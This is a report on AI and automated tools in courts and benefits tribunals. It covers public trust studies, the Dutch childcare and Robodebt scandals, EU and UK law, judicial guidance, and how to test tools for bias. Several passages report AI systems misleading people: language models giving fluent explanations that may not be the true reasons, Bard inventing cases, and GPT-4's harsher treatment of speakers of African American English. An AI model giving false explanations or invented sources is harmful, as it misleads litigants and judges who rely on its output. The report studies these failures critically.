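American opinion seems closer to British opinion. In *Public Perceptions of Judges' Use of AI Tools in Courtroom Decision-Making*, Fine, Berthelot and Marsh (2025) gave 1,800 people scenarios about bail and sentencing. Participants generally preferred judges who relied on their own expertise to judges who used AI, and ratings fell most when the judge relied entirely on AI. The wider public is divided. In a poll of 1,000 registered voters described in Law360's *Judges On AI*, 51% chose the statement that AI would hurt state courts.

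Black participants in the study by Fine and colleagues rated AI-assisted decisions higher on trust and fairness than white and Hispanic participants did. The researchers suggest that some people may see AI as a check on human bias. This would be understandable, given that 84% of Black adults in a survey they cite said that courts and law enforcement treat Black people less fairly than white people.

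But Black participants also gave somewhat higher ratings for legitimacy and procedural justice overall. As a hypothetical example, if Black participants rated a judge 5.0 without AI and 4.6 with it, while white participants gave 4.7 and 4.3, Black participants would rate the AI-assisted judge more highly, but AI would lower the rating by 0.4 points in both groups. The ratings would show that Black participants saw AI as a remedy for bias only if AI lowered their ratings by less than it lowered white participants' ratings, or raised them. Distrust of the courts doesn't fully explain the results either, because Hispanic Americans also tend to trust the courts less than white Americans do, but their ratings did not show the same pattern.

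GPT-4's harsher treatment of speakers of African American English suggests that anyone who hopes AI will be less biased may be disappointed.

People who receive public benefits seem to be more sceptical than others about the use of AI in benefits decisions. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) reports this finding from surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and Britain. Non-recipients overestimated how much recipients trusted AI, even when the researchers paid them for accurate guesses. A tribunal that surveys the general public could therefore underestimate the objections of the people who appear before it. A right of appeal increased trust only slightly, which is discouraging for proposals to have AI decide first and a human hear appeals.

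### A hearing before a machine

Chen, Stremitzer and Tobia tested what might make people more comfortable with AI replacing the judge altogether. In the larger of their two experiments, 5,086 Americans read about John Smith, a 25-year-old who was denied bail after police caught him with four pounds of marijuana. The researchers varied whether a human or an algorithm decided, whether John had a hearing, and whether the decision was interpretable. An interpretable decision followed a flowchart, so John could work out how much each factor had mattered.

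Replacing the human decision-maker with an algorithm lowered the average fairness rating by 0.58 points on a scale from 1 to 7. A hearing raised the rating by 0.29 points and an interpretable decision raised it by 0.30, and neither effect clearly differed between humans and algorithms. Together, the two gains roughly offset the drop, so people rated an algorithm that offered both about as fair as a human who offered neither.

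This is useful if the choice is between a hearing before an algorithm and a human who decides from the papers. But a court could also have a human judge hold a hearing and give a clear decision, and the judge would then score well above the algorithm again. A hearing alone also didn't raise the algorithm's score (about 4.3) to that of a human who held no hearing (about 4.6).

The smaller experiment, with 1,710 people, also included a dispute over a $2,500 camera and a manslaughter sentencing. The algorithm's disadvantage did not differ significantly between the cases, although *Algorithms in the court* describes other research in which people's views of algorithms depended on the task. The type of case mattered more than who decided it. The published figures imply that people rated the fairness of an algorithm's manslaughter sentence at about 4.4, and that of a human arbitrator's refusal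 to refund the camera at 3.6. The researchers suggest that people may see private arbitration as less fair than a public court.

In the bail case, beliefs about accuracy accounted for about 29% of the preference for a human judge, and beliefs about thoroughness for 27%. The sense that the judge understood John accounted for 12%, and the sense that he had a chance to make his arguments for only 2%. These percentages depend on strong assumptions that the researchers could not test. If the percentages are roughly right, evidence that AI is accurate might make people more willing to accept it. Such evidence would be easier to collect for bail decisions than for benefits appeals.

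Language models also make it easier for a system to seem interpretable, because they can give a clear explanation of any result, whether or not that explanation is the true one. John could replicate the flowchart and see what would change the decision. An appellant given a page of fluent reasons could not, but might find them just as reassuring.

### What judges think

Judges tend to doubt that AI will reduce bias. According to Sargeant, a 2023 study by Fine, Le and Miller of 131 US judges' views on risk assessment tools found that 64% did not believe AI held promise for removing bias. The judges worried about biased data, companies' secrecy, and losing the discretion to treat each person as an individual. The field studies of risk scores partly support these concerns, but judges are also not neutral on whether software could correct their own decisions.

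Evidence of human bias may not change judges' minds about AI. Ludwig and colleagues (2024) surveyed 298 members of the German public and 267 judges at Bavarian regional courts about AI in sentencing. Members of the public became more willing to accept it after reading about unequal sentences, but judges did not. Sargeant explains that the judges already knew about the disparities. They may also have seen the disparities as other judges' mistakes, much as most of the junior lawyers in the German dice experiment said the number rolled was irrelevant to their own decisions.

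Judges and the public also seem to disagree about which uses of AI are harmless. In 2025, Solovey, Flanagan and Chen interviewed 12 British judges, from the County Court to the Supreme Court. The judges were open to using AI for legal research and summaries, as long as they remained responsible for the result. American judges make a similar distinction. Amy Cyphert, who co-wrote a study of how they use AI, told West Virginia Explorer that every judge the researchers spoke with wanted decision-making to remain entirely human.

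Yet ratings fell sharply in the British tribunal experiment when AI was used to summarise the bundle. Judges may see a summary as mere preparation for the decision, but many members of the public seem to think that reading the papers is part of the judge's job. Some of the 12 judges also thought it mattered to the parties that a human had engaged with their case, and feared that relying on summaries or draft reasons could erode judges' skills, particularly in the lower courts.

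### The limits of imagined hearings

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who read a short description of somebody else's case. Sargeant cautions that such studies show people's predispositions but cannot establish how they would react to AI in their own case. About a fifth of the people in the bail experiment misremembered whether John had a hearing. A real defendant would be unlikely to make that mistake, so the experiment may understate how much a hearing matters. People reading a description also don't experience a two-year wait for a decision. Someone who objects to AI summaries in a survey might accept one if it brought their own hearing forward by a year, or might object more strongly after losing.

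Some of the reaction may be to the label "AI" rather than to what the software does. In a 2024 experiment by Harašta, Novotná and Šavelka, 75 Czech lawyers and law students read two legal documents, both written by humans, and preferred the one they believed a human had written. In a 2025 study by Schneiders and colleagues, people were more willing to act on legal advice from a language model than from a lawyer when they did not know the source, but not when they knew it.

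Using AI can also change people's opinion of it, though not always for good reasons. In a small American study by Hagan (2024), 15 adults used Google's chatbot Bard to respond to a fictional eviction notice. Their average trust in it rose from 2.7 to 4.2 out of 6, but they did not notice that it had invented cases and referred them to organisations in the wrong places. Appellants might similarly come to trust AI summaries as they get used to them, whether or not the summaries improve.

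These results give tribunals an incentive not to tell appellants about AI summaries, because telling them may reduce their trust. A tribunal that says nothing may avoid that loss, at least until somebody finds out. But appellants would then be unable to correct the summary.

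## What does the law require, and who answers for an automated decision?

A tribunal that does not tell people about its software may be breaking the law, depending on the country and what the software does. The law also determines who must remedy a wrong decision. In the Netherlands and Australia, government agencies, not tribunals, used software to pursue people over benefits, often for money they did not owe. People in both countries appealed, but for years their appeals did not stop the harm.

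### Childcare benefits in the Netherlands

The Dutch state pays part of parents' childcare costs in advance and calculates the exact amount afterwards. In 2013 the tax authority, which runs the scheme, adopted a risk score to choose which applications to check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the score was based partly on whether the applicant had Dutch citizenship, and people without it received higher scores. When the score selected a parent, the authority stopped the payments and a civil servant examined the file without being able to see what had raised the score.

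Suppose 1,000 Dutch parents and 1,000 foreign parents apply, and 5% of each group make a mistake in the paperwork. If the authority checks 100 of the Dutch parents and 300 of the foreign parents, it will find about 5 Dutch parents with mistakes and 15 foreign parents. Three times as many foreign parents are caught, although both groups made mistakes at the same rate. The Dutch software was also trained on examples of correct and incorrect applications. Software trained on these results without accounting for the number of checks would rate foreign parents as more likely to make mistakes, which is another form of the selective labels problem.

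The Venice Commission's *Opinion on the Legal Protection of Citizens* (2021), by the Council of Europe's advisers on constitutional law, explains that the tax authority read the law as "all or nothing". Parents who could not prove part of their costs had to repay the whole year's allowance, sometimes as much as €30,000, and the authority could reclaim payments going back five years. Poorer parents often owed the most because the state had covered up to 96% of their costs. The authority also labelled 25,000 to 35,000 people as malicious or grossly negligent between 2012 and 2019. A parliamentary inquiry reported that 94% of these labels were unjustified.

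The score influenced who came under suspicion, but officials' reading of the law turned small mistakes into ruinous debts. Removing citizenship from the score would have spread the harm more evenly but might not have reduced it. Amnesty International describes the software as a small but important part of the scandal.

Parents who asked what they had done wrong often got no answer, which made it hard to appeal. Some still won in the lower courts, but the tax authority then appealed to the Council of State, the highest administrative court, which upheld the all-or-nothing rule until October 2019. The court then changed its interpretation and required repayments to be proportionate. Parents could appeal to a human judge throughout, but this gave them little protection while the highest court accepted the rule that harmed them.

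The parliamentary inquiry into the Dutch childcare benefits scandal blamed lawmakers and judges as well as officials, and the government resigned in January 2021. The data protection regulator had already found that the tax authority discriminated against people with dual nationality. The authority should have deleted its records of second nationalities in 2014 but still held them for more than 1.4 million people in May 2018, according to NL Times' *Tax Authority discriminated against parents with dual nationality* (2020). DutchNews' *Highest Dutch court accused of ‘discrimination’ after childcare benefits scandal* (2021) reported that the regulator's chairman later accused the Council of State of discrimination too.

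In November 2021 the regulator imposed fines of €2.75 million on the tax authority. Its decision, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Besluit tot boeteoplegging* (2021), cites the basic requirement in EU law that organisations process personal data lawfully and fairly. That requirement applies whether or not a human makes the final decision. A fine may embarrass a public body, but no official has to pay it. A lawyer at Pinsent Masons pointed out that the money in this case came from taxpayers and went back into the government budget that funds the tax authority.

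### Robodebt in Australia

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which ran from July 2015 to November 2019, used simple arithmetic and no machine learning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) sets out the steps. The software divided a person's annual income, taken from tax records, equally among the year's fortnights and compared this average with the income the person had reported for each fortnight on benefits. If the average was higher, the person had to show that they had not under-reported their income. If they failed, the government demanded repayment.

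Suppose a woman works for 13 fortnights of the year and earns A$2,000 in each, or A$26,000 in total. In the other 13 she has no work, correctly reports no income and receives A$500 a fortnight in benefits. The software assumes that she earned A$1,000 in every fortnight. If benefits fall by 50 cents for each dollar earned above A$100 a fortnight, it calculates that she should have received only A$50 a fortnight. It therefore concludes that she owes 13 × A$450, or A$5,850, when she owes nothing.

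The calculation would have been right for somebody who earned A$1,000 every fortnight. Its errors therefore fell on people with casual or irregular work, who are common among benefit recipients. The Federal Court of Australia found in *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (No 2)* (2021) that this should have been obvious to the ministers and senior officials in charge. The government unlawfully claimed at least A$1.763 billion from about 433,000 people and recovered about A$751 million from 381,000 of them. One mother told the court that her son had killed himself after receiving a demand for money he did not owe.

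Many of the people who appealed won. The Canberra Times' *Like reading your own obituary* reports that in 431 cases the Administrative Appeals Tribunal was not satisfied that debts based on averaging were accurate. In another 114 it accepted averaging without considering the legal rules that might forbid it. These 545 decisions amount to about one for every 800 people with a debt, so most never received a ruling.

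The tribunal heard these cases in private and did not publish its decisions. The government could have appealed to the tribunal's second tier, where the decisions would have become public, but instead it accepted defeat in individual cases and kept using averaging for everyone else. Dutch appeals had failed because the highest court upheld the rule. In Australia, appeals failed to stop averaging because the government could ignore the tribunal's reasoning.

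Officials had received warnings from the start. The Federal Court of Australia's judgment on compensation, *Prygodicz v Commonwealth of Australia (Robodebt settlement)* (2026), quotes the 2023 findings of a royal commission, a type of public inquiry. The commission found that government lawyers had advised in 2014 that averaging might not comply with the law. It also found that the proposal that went to cabinet in 2015 did not mention averaging and falsely said that the way officials assessed income would not change.

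The National Anti-Corruption Commission investigated six people whom the inquiry had referred to it. It found that one official had intentionally misled colleagues preparing the cabinet proposal, and that another had intentionally misled the ombudsman in 2017. It cleared the other four of corruption. Nobody will face prosecution as a result, because the Commission found too little admissible evidence to prove an offence. Key statements made during its own investigation cannot be used in criminal proceedings.

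The government refunded the money and agreed to pay A$112 million in 2021. Documents from the royal commission then led to a new claim that officials had known the scheme was unlawful, or had been reckless about it. In 2026 the court approved a further settlement of up to A$548.5 million. About 125,000 people will share A$475 million of this as compensation, according to SBS. Taxpayers bore the cost, as in the Netherlands. No court tried the claim about what officials knew, so the settlement does not establish that any of them broke the law.

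### When does advice become the decision?

Article 22 of the EU's data protection law, the GDPR, gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly serious effects. It makes exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions authorised by a law with suitable safeguards. An organisation might try to avoid Article 22 by having an employee approve whatever the software recommends.

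In the 2023 *SCHUFA* case, a German bank had refused a woman a loan after receiving her score from SCHUFA, a credit agency. SCHUFA argued that it only produced the score and that the bank made the decision. The EU's Court of Justice held that calculating the score was itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. If the court had accepted SCHUFA's argument, neither company might have had to answer for the refusal, because the agency would say that it had decided nothing and the bank might be unable to explain the score.

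The Dutch tax authority used a score to select parents and stopped their payments, and a civil servant examined the files afterwards. Under the reasoning in *SCHUFA*, a score used in this way could count as the decision. The law is less clear when a judge considers a score along with other evidence. A court would need to know how often the score changed the result. The rate of agreement between judge and score is not enough, because the judge in Wisconsin usually agreed with the score even without seeing it.

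It is even less clear how the ruling applies to a summary. A summary that omits an asylum seeker's religious conversion could determine the outcome, but it does not recommend one. *SCHUFA* concerned a number that the bank relied on, and the court did not have to consider software that influences a decision by leaving something out. Criminal courts in the EU also come under a separate directive, which similarly restricts fully automated decisions.

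The UK has relaxed its version of Article 22. Under the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025, organisations can generally make significant decisions by software alone. They must tell people about these decisions and let them comment, obtain human intervention and contest the result. The rules apply to decisions without "meaningful" human involvement, and ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful. This power is awkward in benefits and asylum appeals, where a government department made the original decision.

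Stricter rules still apply to sensitive data, including information about health. The appeal of the man with the back injury depends on medical evidence, so a machine could not decide it under the Act's general permission. An automated decision would require either his explicit consent, or a basis in law or contract together with a substantial public interest. His consent might not be freely given if the alternative were a two-year wait.

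The law can also leave a gap when software acts without a human decision. In *Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, a 2018 Australian case, a taxpayer received a computer-generated letter that seemed to say a lump sum would settle his tax debt, including interest. He paid, and the tax office later asked for more. Most of the judges held that the letter was not a binding decision because no official had gone through the mental process of deciding to waive the interest. A person who receives an official letter cannot tell whether anyone went through that process. The dissenting judge warned that the law had to adapt to automated decisions.

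Some benefits laws make a named official responsible for decisions made by computer. UK law has done so since 1998, and Australian social security law has a similar provision. Making an official responsible does not make a decision correct. Robodebt would still have been unlawful with a responsible official, because its calculation did not follow the benefits rules.

### What must a party be told?

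The leading American case on secret risk scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis received a six-year prison sentence after pleading guilty to two charges connected with a car used in a shooting. The report for the sentencing judge included COMPAS scores that rated him high risk. He argued that he could not check whether the scores were accurate because the company that made COMPAS kept its method secret.

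The court rejected Loomis's appeal. It reasoned that he could see the scores and check the information behind them, which came from public records and his own answers. But a defendant who confirms that he has three previous convictions still can't tell whether each one adds 3 or 10 percentage points to his predicted risk, or whether the weights make the score too high for people like him.

The court did limit how judges could use COMPAS. A score must not determine whether somebody goes to prison or for how long, and the judge must give reasons for the sentence that are independent of the score. Reports that include the scores must also warn judges that the method is secret, that the scores describe groups and not individuals, and that some studies have questioned whether they treat minorities fairly. These warnings are accurate but of limited use, because a judge who knows that a score may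 be biased still does not know whether it is too high for this defendant, or by how much.

In a separate opinion, Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote that the court's limited understanding of COMPAS had been a significant problem, since neither side's lawyers could answer many of the judges' questions about how the tool worked. The company behind COMPAS had asked to file a brief, but the court had refused.

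In 2025 the EU's Court of Justice went much further in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria*. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit check. The court held that she was entitled to an explanation of how the check had used her data to reach its result. Telling her how the result would have changed if her data had been different might be enough, but giving her a complicated formula would not, because she would be unlikely to understand it.

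The court also ruled that a company claiming its method is a trade secret must show the disputed information to a regulator or court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. A similar procedure could have helped in *Loomis*. The company would have disclosed the weights to the judge in confidence, and an independent expert could have tested them.

This type of explanation is fairly easy to produce for a weighted sum. The company can change the number of convictions from three to two and report the new score. A language model has no fixed weight for each fact, so a tribunal would have to run a counterfactual test on the appellant's file many times. Asking the model to explain itself would take much less work, but its explanation might not be true.

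*Dun & Bradstreet* also concerns automated decisions, so a tribunal could argue that it need not explain a tool that only helped a judge prepare, which is how courts now mostly use language models. The parties might then have no right to learn about a summary that shaped the hearing, although they could demand an explanation of an automated score. The EU's AI Act partly fills this gap with a right to an explanation of the role that a high-risk AI system played in a decision.

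### Which court tools are high-risk in the EU?

The AI Act puts duties on both the companies that supply AI and the courts that use it. It treats AI as high-risk if a judicial authority uses it to help research or interpret facts and law, or to apply the law to a case. Separate entries in the Act's high-risk list cover the software that public agencies use to decide who qualifies for benefits or asylum. Purely administrative tools, such as those that remove names from judgments, are not high-risk.

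The Act also exempts some tools on the list if they pose no significant risk. A tool may qualify if it performs a narrow procedural task, improves work a human has already finished, detects unusual patterns in past decisions, or does preparatory work. The exemption never applies to a tool that profiles people, meaning it evaluates their behaviour, reliability or other personal characteristics. The table shows how the Act would probably apply to the main uses.

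| Use in a court or tribunal | Likely status under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Recommending a result or giving a second opinion | High-risk |
| Predicting whether a defendant will reoffend | High-risk, and banned if based only on profiling or personality |
| Summarising the evidence | Uncertain |
| Checking a finished draft for gaps | Possibly exempt |
| Comparing members' past decisions | Possibly exempt if it does not profile anyone |
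| Removing names from judgments | Not high-risk |

Summaries are the hardest to classify. A supplier could call them preparatory work, but they also help a judge research the facts, which the Act lists as a high-risk use. A summary that points out inconsistencies in an appellant's story might also count as evaluating the appellant's reliability. The supplier has to document its initial assessment, but because it makes that assessment itself, it has an obvious temptation to choose the exemption.

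Suppliers of high-risk tools must examine their data for possible bias, keep technical records, and design the tool so that people can oversee it. Public bodies that use such a tool must first assess its effects on fundamental rights. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, but the EU postponed them through an amending regulation that took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The National Law Review reports that the duties now start on 2 December 2027 for tools on the Act's list of high-risk uses, which includes tools for courts. The original Act gave tools already in use by public authorities until August 2030 to comply, so some courts may have longer.

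The amendments may also make bias easier to detect. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that they widen the legal basis for processing personal data for this purpose. A tribunal cannot compare a tool's errors by ethnicity or disability without knowing something about who belongs to each group. The Dutch tax authority's use of nationality was unlawful, but an auditor would have needed similar data to prove that its score disadvantaged foreign parents.

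The AI Act would probably not have prevented Robodebt. Its definition of AI is not meant to cover software that only follows rules written entirely by people, and Robodebt's averaging of income was such a rule. A government that wants to prevent similar failures needs a law that applies to automated decisions in general.

### What may judges delegate?

In a UNESCO survey cited in *Bias in Adjudication and the Promise of AI* (Lopes, 2025), 44% of the judicial workers who responded were using tools such as ChatGPT. Most of the rules for these tools are guidance from senior judges or court administrators rather than legislation.

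| | What judges may delegate | Disclosure and records |
|---|---|---|
| England and Wales (guidance of October 2025) | Summaries and administrative work, but AI is not recommended for legal research or analysis | No general duty to tell the parties |
| Kerala, India (policy of July 2025) | Limited help from approved tools, but no findings, orders or judgments | Courts must record each use and how a person checked it |
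| US federal courts (interim guidance of July 2025) | No core judicial functions, with details left to each court | Judges should consider whether to disclose |
| Brazil (resolution of March 2025) | Drafting under a judge's supervision, with bans and safeguards for riskier uses | The judge may choose whether to mention it |

All four leave the decision to a human, but they set different limits on AI assistance. Under the English guidance, judges are personally responsible for anything produced in their name and should read the underlying documents. That reading takes up much of the time a summary saves, so a tribunal with a large backlog has a reason to prefer that its judges not follow the guidance too strictly.

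Kerala's policy for its district courts is stricter in theory, because it forbids judges to use AI to reach any finding. A judge could still break this rule without noticing. For example, a judge might ask AI only to list the disputed issues, but if the list leaves one out, the judge may never make a finding on it. The requirement to keep records is therefore at least as valuable as the ban. If an appellant later complains about an omission, somebody can look up which tool the judge used and how they checked it.

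Ferrari, Narang and Chien (2025), in *JudgeGPT*, attribute the difference between Brazil and the United States partly to how each country runs its courts. Brazil has a National Council of Justice that can set rules for the whole judiciary. Ferrari, a Brazilian judge, belonged to the Council's working group on regulating generative AI. The Council's rules forbid courts to predict reoffending from personality traits and require safeguards for other high-risk uses. American courts are more decentralised and have mostly relied on local experiments. A defendant might therefore have a risk score in one American county but not in the next, and Brazilian courts could not use some scores at all.

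Rules for judges also have to cover their staff. In 2025 two US federal judges, in New Jersey and Mississippi, withdrew rulings that contained serious errors, including invented quotations. They later explained that an intern and a law clerk had used AI to prepare the drafts, which were issued before the usual checks. Both judges took responsibility. Lawyers in the cases found the mistakes because they could compare the rulings with the sources.

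Guidance also gives the parties little they can enforce. In England, a judge who relies on a summary without reading the documents has ignored the guidance, but to challenge the decision, the losing party would normally have to show that the hearing was unfair or the decision legally wrong. They would first have to find out that the judge had relied on the summary.

### Who controls the tool?

The European Convention on Human Rights guarantees a hearing before an independent and impartial tribunal. Lopes examines how AI could threaten this guarantee, each side's right to respond to the other's case, and the duty to give reasons. Software makes it possible to influence many decisions without instructing any judge, whereas the usual worry about independence is that a minister might tell a judge how to decide.

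Suppose a government department pays for the summary tool that immigration judges use, and asks the vendor to shorten the summaries to save money. The new version keeps the page of reasons for refusing asylum but drops details from the applicant's much longer statement. Applicants start losing more often, though nobody has changed the law or intended to influence the results. Someone examining the change alone could not tell whether the department had intended this outcome.

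In England and Wales, an agency of the Ministry of Justice provides the judges' technology, and the Home Office is a party to every asylum appeal. There is no evidence that either has used Copilot to influence decisions. But appellants have to trust that no part of the government will, because they have no way of checking. The risk would be greater in the US immigration courts, where the administration has already removed judges who granted asylum often. Software that flagged judges with unusually high grant rates would make it easier to choose whom to remove.

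A private vendor may refuse to disclose how its tool works, as in *Loomis*, or update a language model in a way that changes its answers. A court that tested the old version would know little about the new one. To remain in control, judges would need a contract that lets them approve changes and test each version before using it, and that keeps their questions to the tool confidential.

Courts could build their own tools, as some in Brazil and China have done. This reduces their dependence on ministers and vendors, but an individual judge may also need protection from senior judges. A record of everything a judge asks the software would help to investigate a complaint, but it would also let a court president see that the judge had been considering an unpopular decision. An independent auditor could hold the records and release them only when a party has a good reason to see them.

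In France, it has been a crime since 2019 to reuse judges' names from published decisions to evaluate, compare or predict how they decide. The law protects judges from pressure and from lawyers who want to choose the most favourable court, but it would also prevent outsiders from using those names to repeat the American asylum research. Judges' independence is a reason to limit who can use such comparisons to discipline them, but a weaker reason to hide large differences between judges from the public.

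### Is a human in the loop a real safeguard?

Nearly all these laws and guidelines rely on a human who can reject what the software produces. Critics call this a weak safeguard. Ben Green reviewed 41 policies on human oversight in 2022 and concluded that people are generally unable to provide the oversight these policies require, and that requiring it can make a flawed tool look acceptable. The requirement also lets agencies and vendors blame the human overseer when a decision is wrong.

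A human reviewer can make the results worse. Suppose software decides 1,000 claims and gets 100 wrong. A hurried reviewer corrects 30 of the mistakes but also changes 45 of the 900 correct decisions. That leaves 115 wrong decisions, all approved by a human. Most bail judges in the mid-Atlantic study also made the results worse when they overrode the algorithm.

The AI Act requires high-risk tools to help the people overseeing them remain aware of automation bias. The German dice experiment suggests that awareness alone may not achieve much. The Act also requires users to choose overseers with the necessary training, competence and authority, which is more promising. The Dutch civil servants who examined suspicious applications could not see the reasons for a high score, so they were poorly placed to disagree with it.

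Defenders of human oversight can point to Robodebt as an example of what happens without it. An official who called an employer or looked at a few payslips could have seen that someone had worked only half the year. The scheme instead left this check to the person accused of owing money, who might have to find evidence from several years earlier. People who did not reply, or could not find their payslips, received a debt that nobody had checked.

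A human can also ask a question that the software's designers did not think of, and has to answer for the decision if it is wrong. Lopes argues that these features of a human hearing matter for procedural fairness, so replacing biased judges with biased machines would not be an even exchange. A tribunal member who is free to reject the software's summary helps the man with the back injury if she reads his physiotherapist's letter and asks him about it, but that freedom may make no difference if she has twenty minutes for the whole file.

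The two sides are partly talking about different kinds of error. A careful reviewer can correct a mistake about one person, such as a missing payslip. But when the rule itself is wrong, correcting one case at a time leaves everyone else's decision in place, as happened with Robodebt when the Australian tribunal rejected averaging 431 times. Senior officials and lawyers also knew about the problem, so the scheme did have humans in the loop, but those with the power to stop it did not do so.

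Preventing that type of failure requires someone outside the agency who can examine the whole system. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) recommended that Australia consider giving an independent body the power to audit automated decisions for fairness and bias. It also recommended publishing the rules and algorithms behind those decisions, and publishing tribunal decisions that raise important legal points. In the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Government Response* (2023), the government accepted all the numbered recommendations at least in principle and promised a consistent legal framework for automated decisions. More than two years later, the independent member of parliament Kate Chaney was still calling for such a framework in *NACC's report on Robodebt is cold comfort for impacted families* (2026).

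## How could a tribunal find out whether its tool reduces bias?

An independent auditor of British courts and tribunals would find few studies to build on. Only seven of the 45 tools that Sargeant mapped for the Nuffield Foundation in July 2026 had a public evaluation. The government carried out three of these evaluations, academics carried out three, and a vendor paid for the other. Twelve of the 45 tools were for courts and tribunals, and only one had a public evaluation, a survey of people who used the tool to search documents.

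Most of the evaluations dealt with speed or staff satisfaction. Even a randomised trial shows little about fairness if it measures something else. Caddy, for example, is a language model assistant that drafts answers for advisers at the charity Citizens Advice. Its developers randomly sent advisers' questions either to Caddy or to a human supervisor. They have published only some headline results, which omit the size of the trial and cover the advisers' experience but not what happened to the people they advised.

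### What to measure

Suppose a benefits tribunal wants to know whether a summary tool reduces bias against people who use interpreters. Without the tool, 55% of appellants who don't use an interpreter win, compared with 45% of those who do. With the tool, the figures are 54% and 49%, so the gap narrows from 10 percentage points to 5.

If the tribunal assigned the tool to appeals at random, it could compare the gap in outcomes between groups in appeals decided with and without it. A difference too large to be luck must come from the tool. As with any disparity, the tribunal still cannot tell how much of the gap without the tool was bias.

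The tool could narrow the gap by introducing a bias. If the appeals with interpreters really were weaker by 10 points, the tool has favoured them. The tribunal could check by having experienced members decide a sample of the files again, without knowing the original result or whether the tool was involved. Several members would need to read each file, because experts often disagree. When Mehmood and colleagues asked two Pakistani lawyers which of two judgments was better, the lawyers agreed only 73% of the time.

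### Tests before anyone relies on the tool

A tribunal can begin counterfactual testing, which changes one detail of a file and runs the tool again, before it uses the tool on a real appeal. To test a summary tool, it could take closed files and add a decisive document to each, such as a physiotherapist's letter. It would then make two versions of each file, one in which the appellant used an interpreter and one in which they did not, and compare how often the summaries leave out the letter. Because the testers added the letter themselves, they know that a good summary should mention it.

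This test can show that the tool treats the two versions differently, but not whether a member would have noticed the omission. Invented changes may also be neater than the differences between real files. Real files from people who use interpreters may contain poor translations and foreign medical records, so the tribunal should also compare the tool's accuracy on real files from different groups. Sargeant describes a 2021 study by Mistica and colleagues of Australian software that directs requests for free legal help to the right team. On a scale from 0 to 1, its accuracy was 0.67 overall but 0.54 for older people. The difference remained within individual areas of law, so older people's different legal problems did not explain it.

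Past files may also differ from the ones the tool will handle in use. Hospitals check for this with a silent trial, in which software runs on new patients' data but doctors never see its output. *The silent trial* describes one for a program that predicts whether a blockage is causing an infant's swollen kidney. The program's AUC fell from 0.90 to 0.50, which is no better than chance. The new patients differed in age and in which kidney was affected, and the image format had changed. After the researchers dealt with these problems, the AUC rose to between 0.85 and 0.91.

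A tribunal could run its summary tool silently on every new appeal for six months. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a hospital trial of that length, covering 1,052 admissions. The hospital could check each prediction against how long the child actually stayed. A tribunal has no such outcome to check against, but it could compare each summary with the member's written reasons. If the reasons rely on a letter that the summary omitted, the tool has missed something important. The comparison will not reveal the omission if the member overlooked the letter too.

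Silent trials put no appellant at risk, so tribunals have little excuse for skipping them. However, the trials cannot show how members would react to the tool. Tribunals would also have to work out many of the details themselves, because even healthcare has no formal guidance on how to run silent trials, according to *Clinical AI Beyond Development*.

### Randomly assigning the tool

A tribunal can measure the tool's effect on decisions only if some members use it. The UK government's *Guidance on the Impact Evaluation of AI Interventions*, updated in July 2025, tells departments to consider an experiment before any other method. Departments can randomise who gets the tool, who gets it first, or who receives training and encouragement to use it.

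A tribunal can randomly assign the tool to either cases or members. If it randomises by case, as in the Wisconsin trial of the Public Safety Assessment, each member decides some appeals with the tool and some without, so differences in how strict members are largely cancel out. But a member who learns from the tool's summaries to look for physiotherapists' letters may start looking for them in every file, which would make the tool's effect seem smaller. Randomising by member avoids this problem but usually requires more cases.

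In their Wisconsin study, Ben-Michael and colleagues assumed that the score could affect defendants' behaviour only through the judge's decision. A judge who told a defendant about the score might have violated this assumption. A tribunal has less reason to keep its tool secret during an experiment, because it would be measuring the tool's effect on the decision itself. It could even let parties correct the summaries. The experiment would then measure the combined effect of summaries and corrections, which is what the tribunal needs to know if it plans to use them together.

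The tribunal also has to know what members do without the tool. If they already use public chatbots, the trial will compare one AI with another. A third group could test a different form of help, such as AI that highlights important passages. In a 2024 experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, which Sargeant describes, this kind of highlighting cut the time 206 American law students needed for legal tasks by 30%, with no measured loss of quality. AI summaries made no difference to their performance. Highlighting also keeps readers in the original document, where they can more easily notice an omission.

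A tribunal could also have its members decide invented appeals, randomly varying whether the appellant uses an interpreter and whether the member has the tool. The files would otherwise be identical, so any difference in outcomes between appellants with and without interpreters, beyond what chance would produce, would be bias. A trial on real appeals cannot establish this. However, members who know that nobody's benefits are at stake may read the files more or less carefully than usual.

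### How many cases would a trial need?

A trial of the tool's effect on a gap has four cells: people with and without interpreters, each with and without the tool. If each cell contains *n* cases and the true success rate is *p*, the variance of its measured rate is *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, or 0.25/*n* when *p* is 50%. The change in the gap combines all four rates, so its variance is 4 × 0.25/*n* = 1/*n*, and its standard error is 1/√*n*.

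By the usual standard, a result is significant if chance alone would produce one at least that large less than 5% of the time, which means it must be at least 1.96 standard errors from zero. To have an 80% chance of reaching that threshold (80% power), the true change has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.80 in total. For a 5-point change,

*n* = (2.80/0.05)² = 3,136.

With four cells, the trial needs 12,544 cases. Detecting a 5-point change in the overall success rate would take only a quarter as many, so a trial designed to measure a tool's general effect will usually be too small to measure its effect on bias.

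The calculation assumes that the two groups are the same size, that cases are independent, that about half of appeals succeed, and that the researchers planned this one comparison in advance. The table shows the results under other conditions.

| Condition | Cases needed |
|---|---|
| 5-point change, equal groups, cases randomised | 12,544 |
| Only 20% of appellants use interpreters | 19,600 |
| Members randomised instead of cases | 25,088 |
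| 2.5-point change | 50,176 |
| Encouragement randomised instead of access | about 139,000 |

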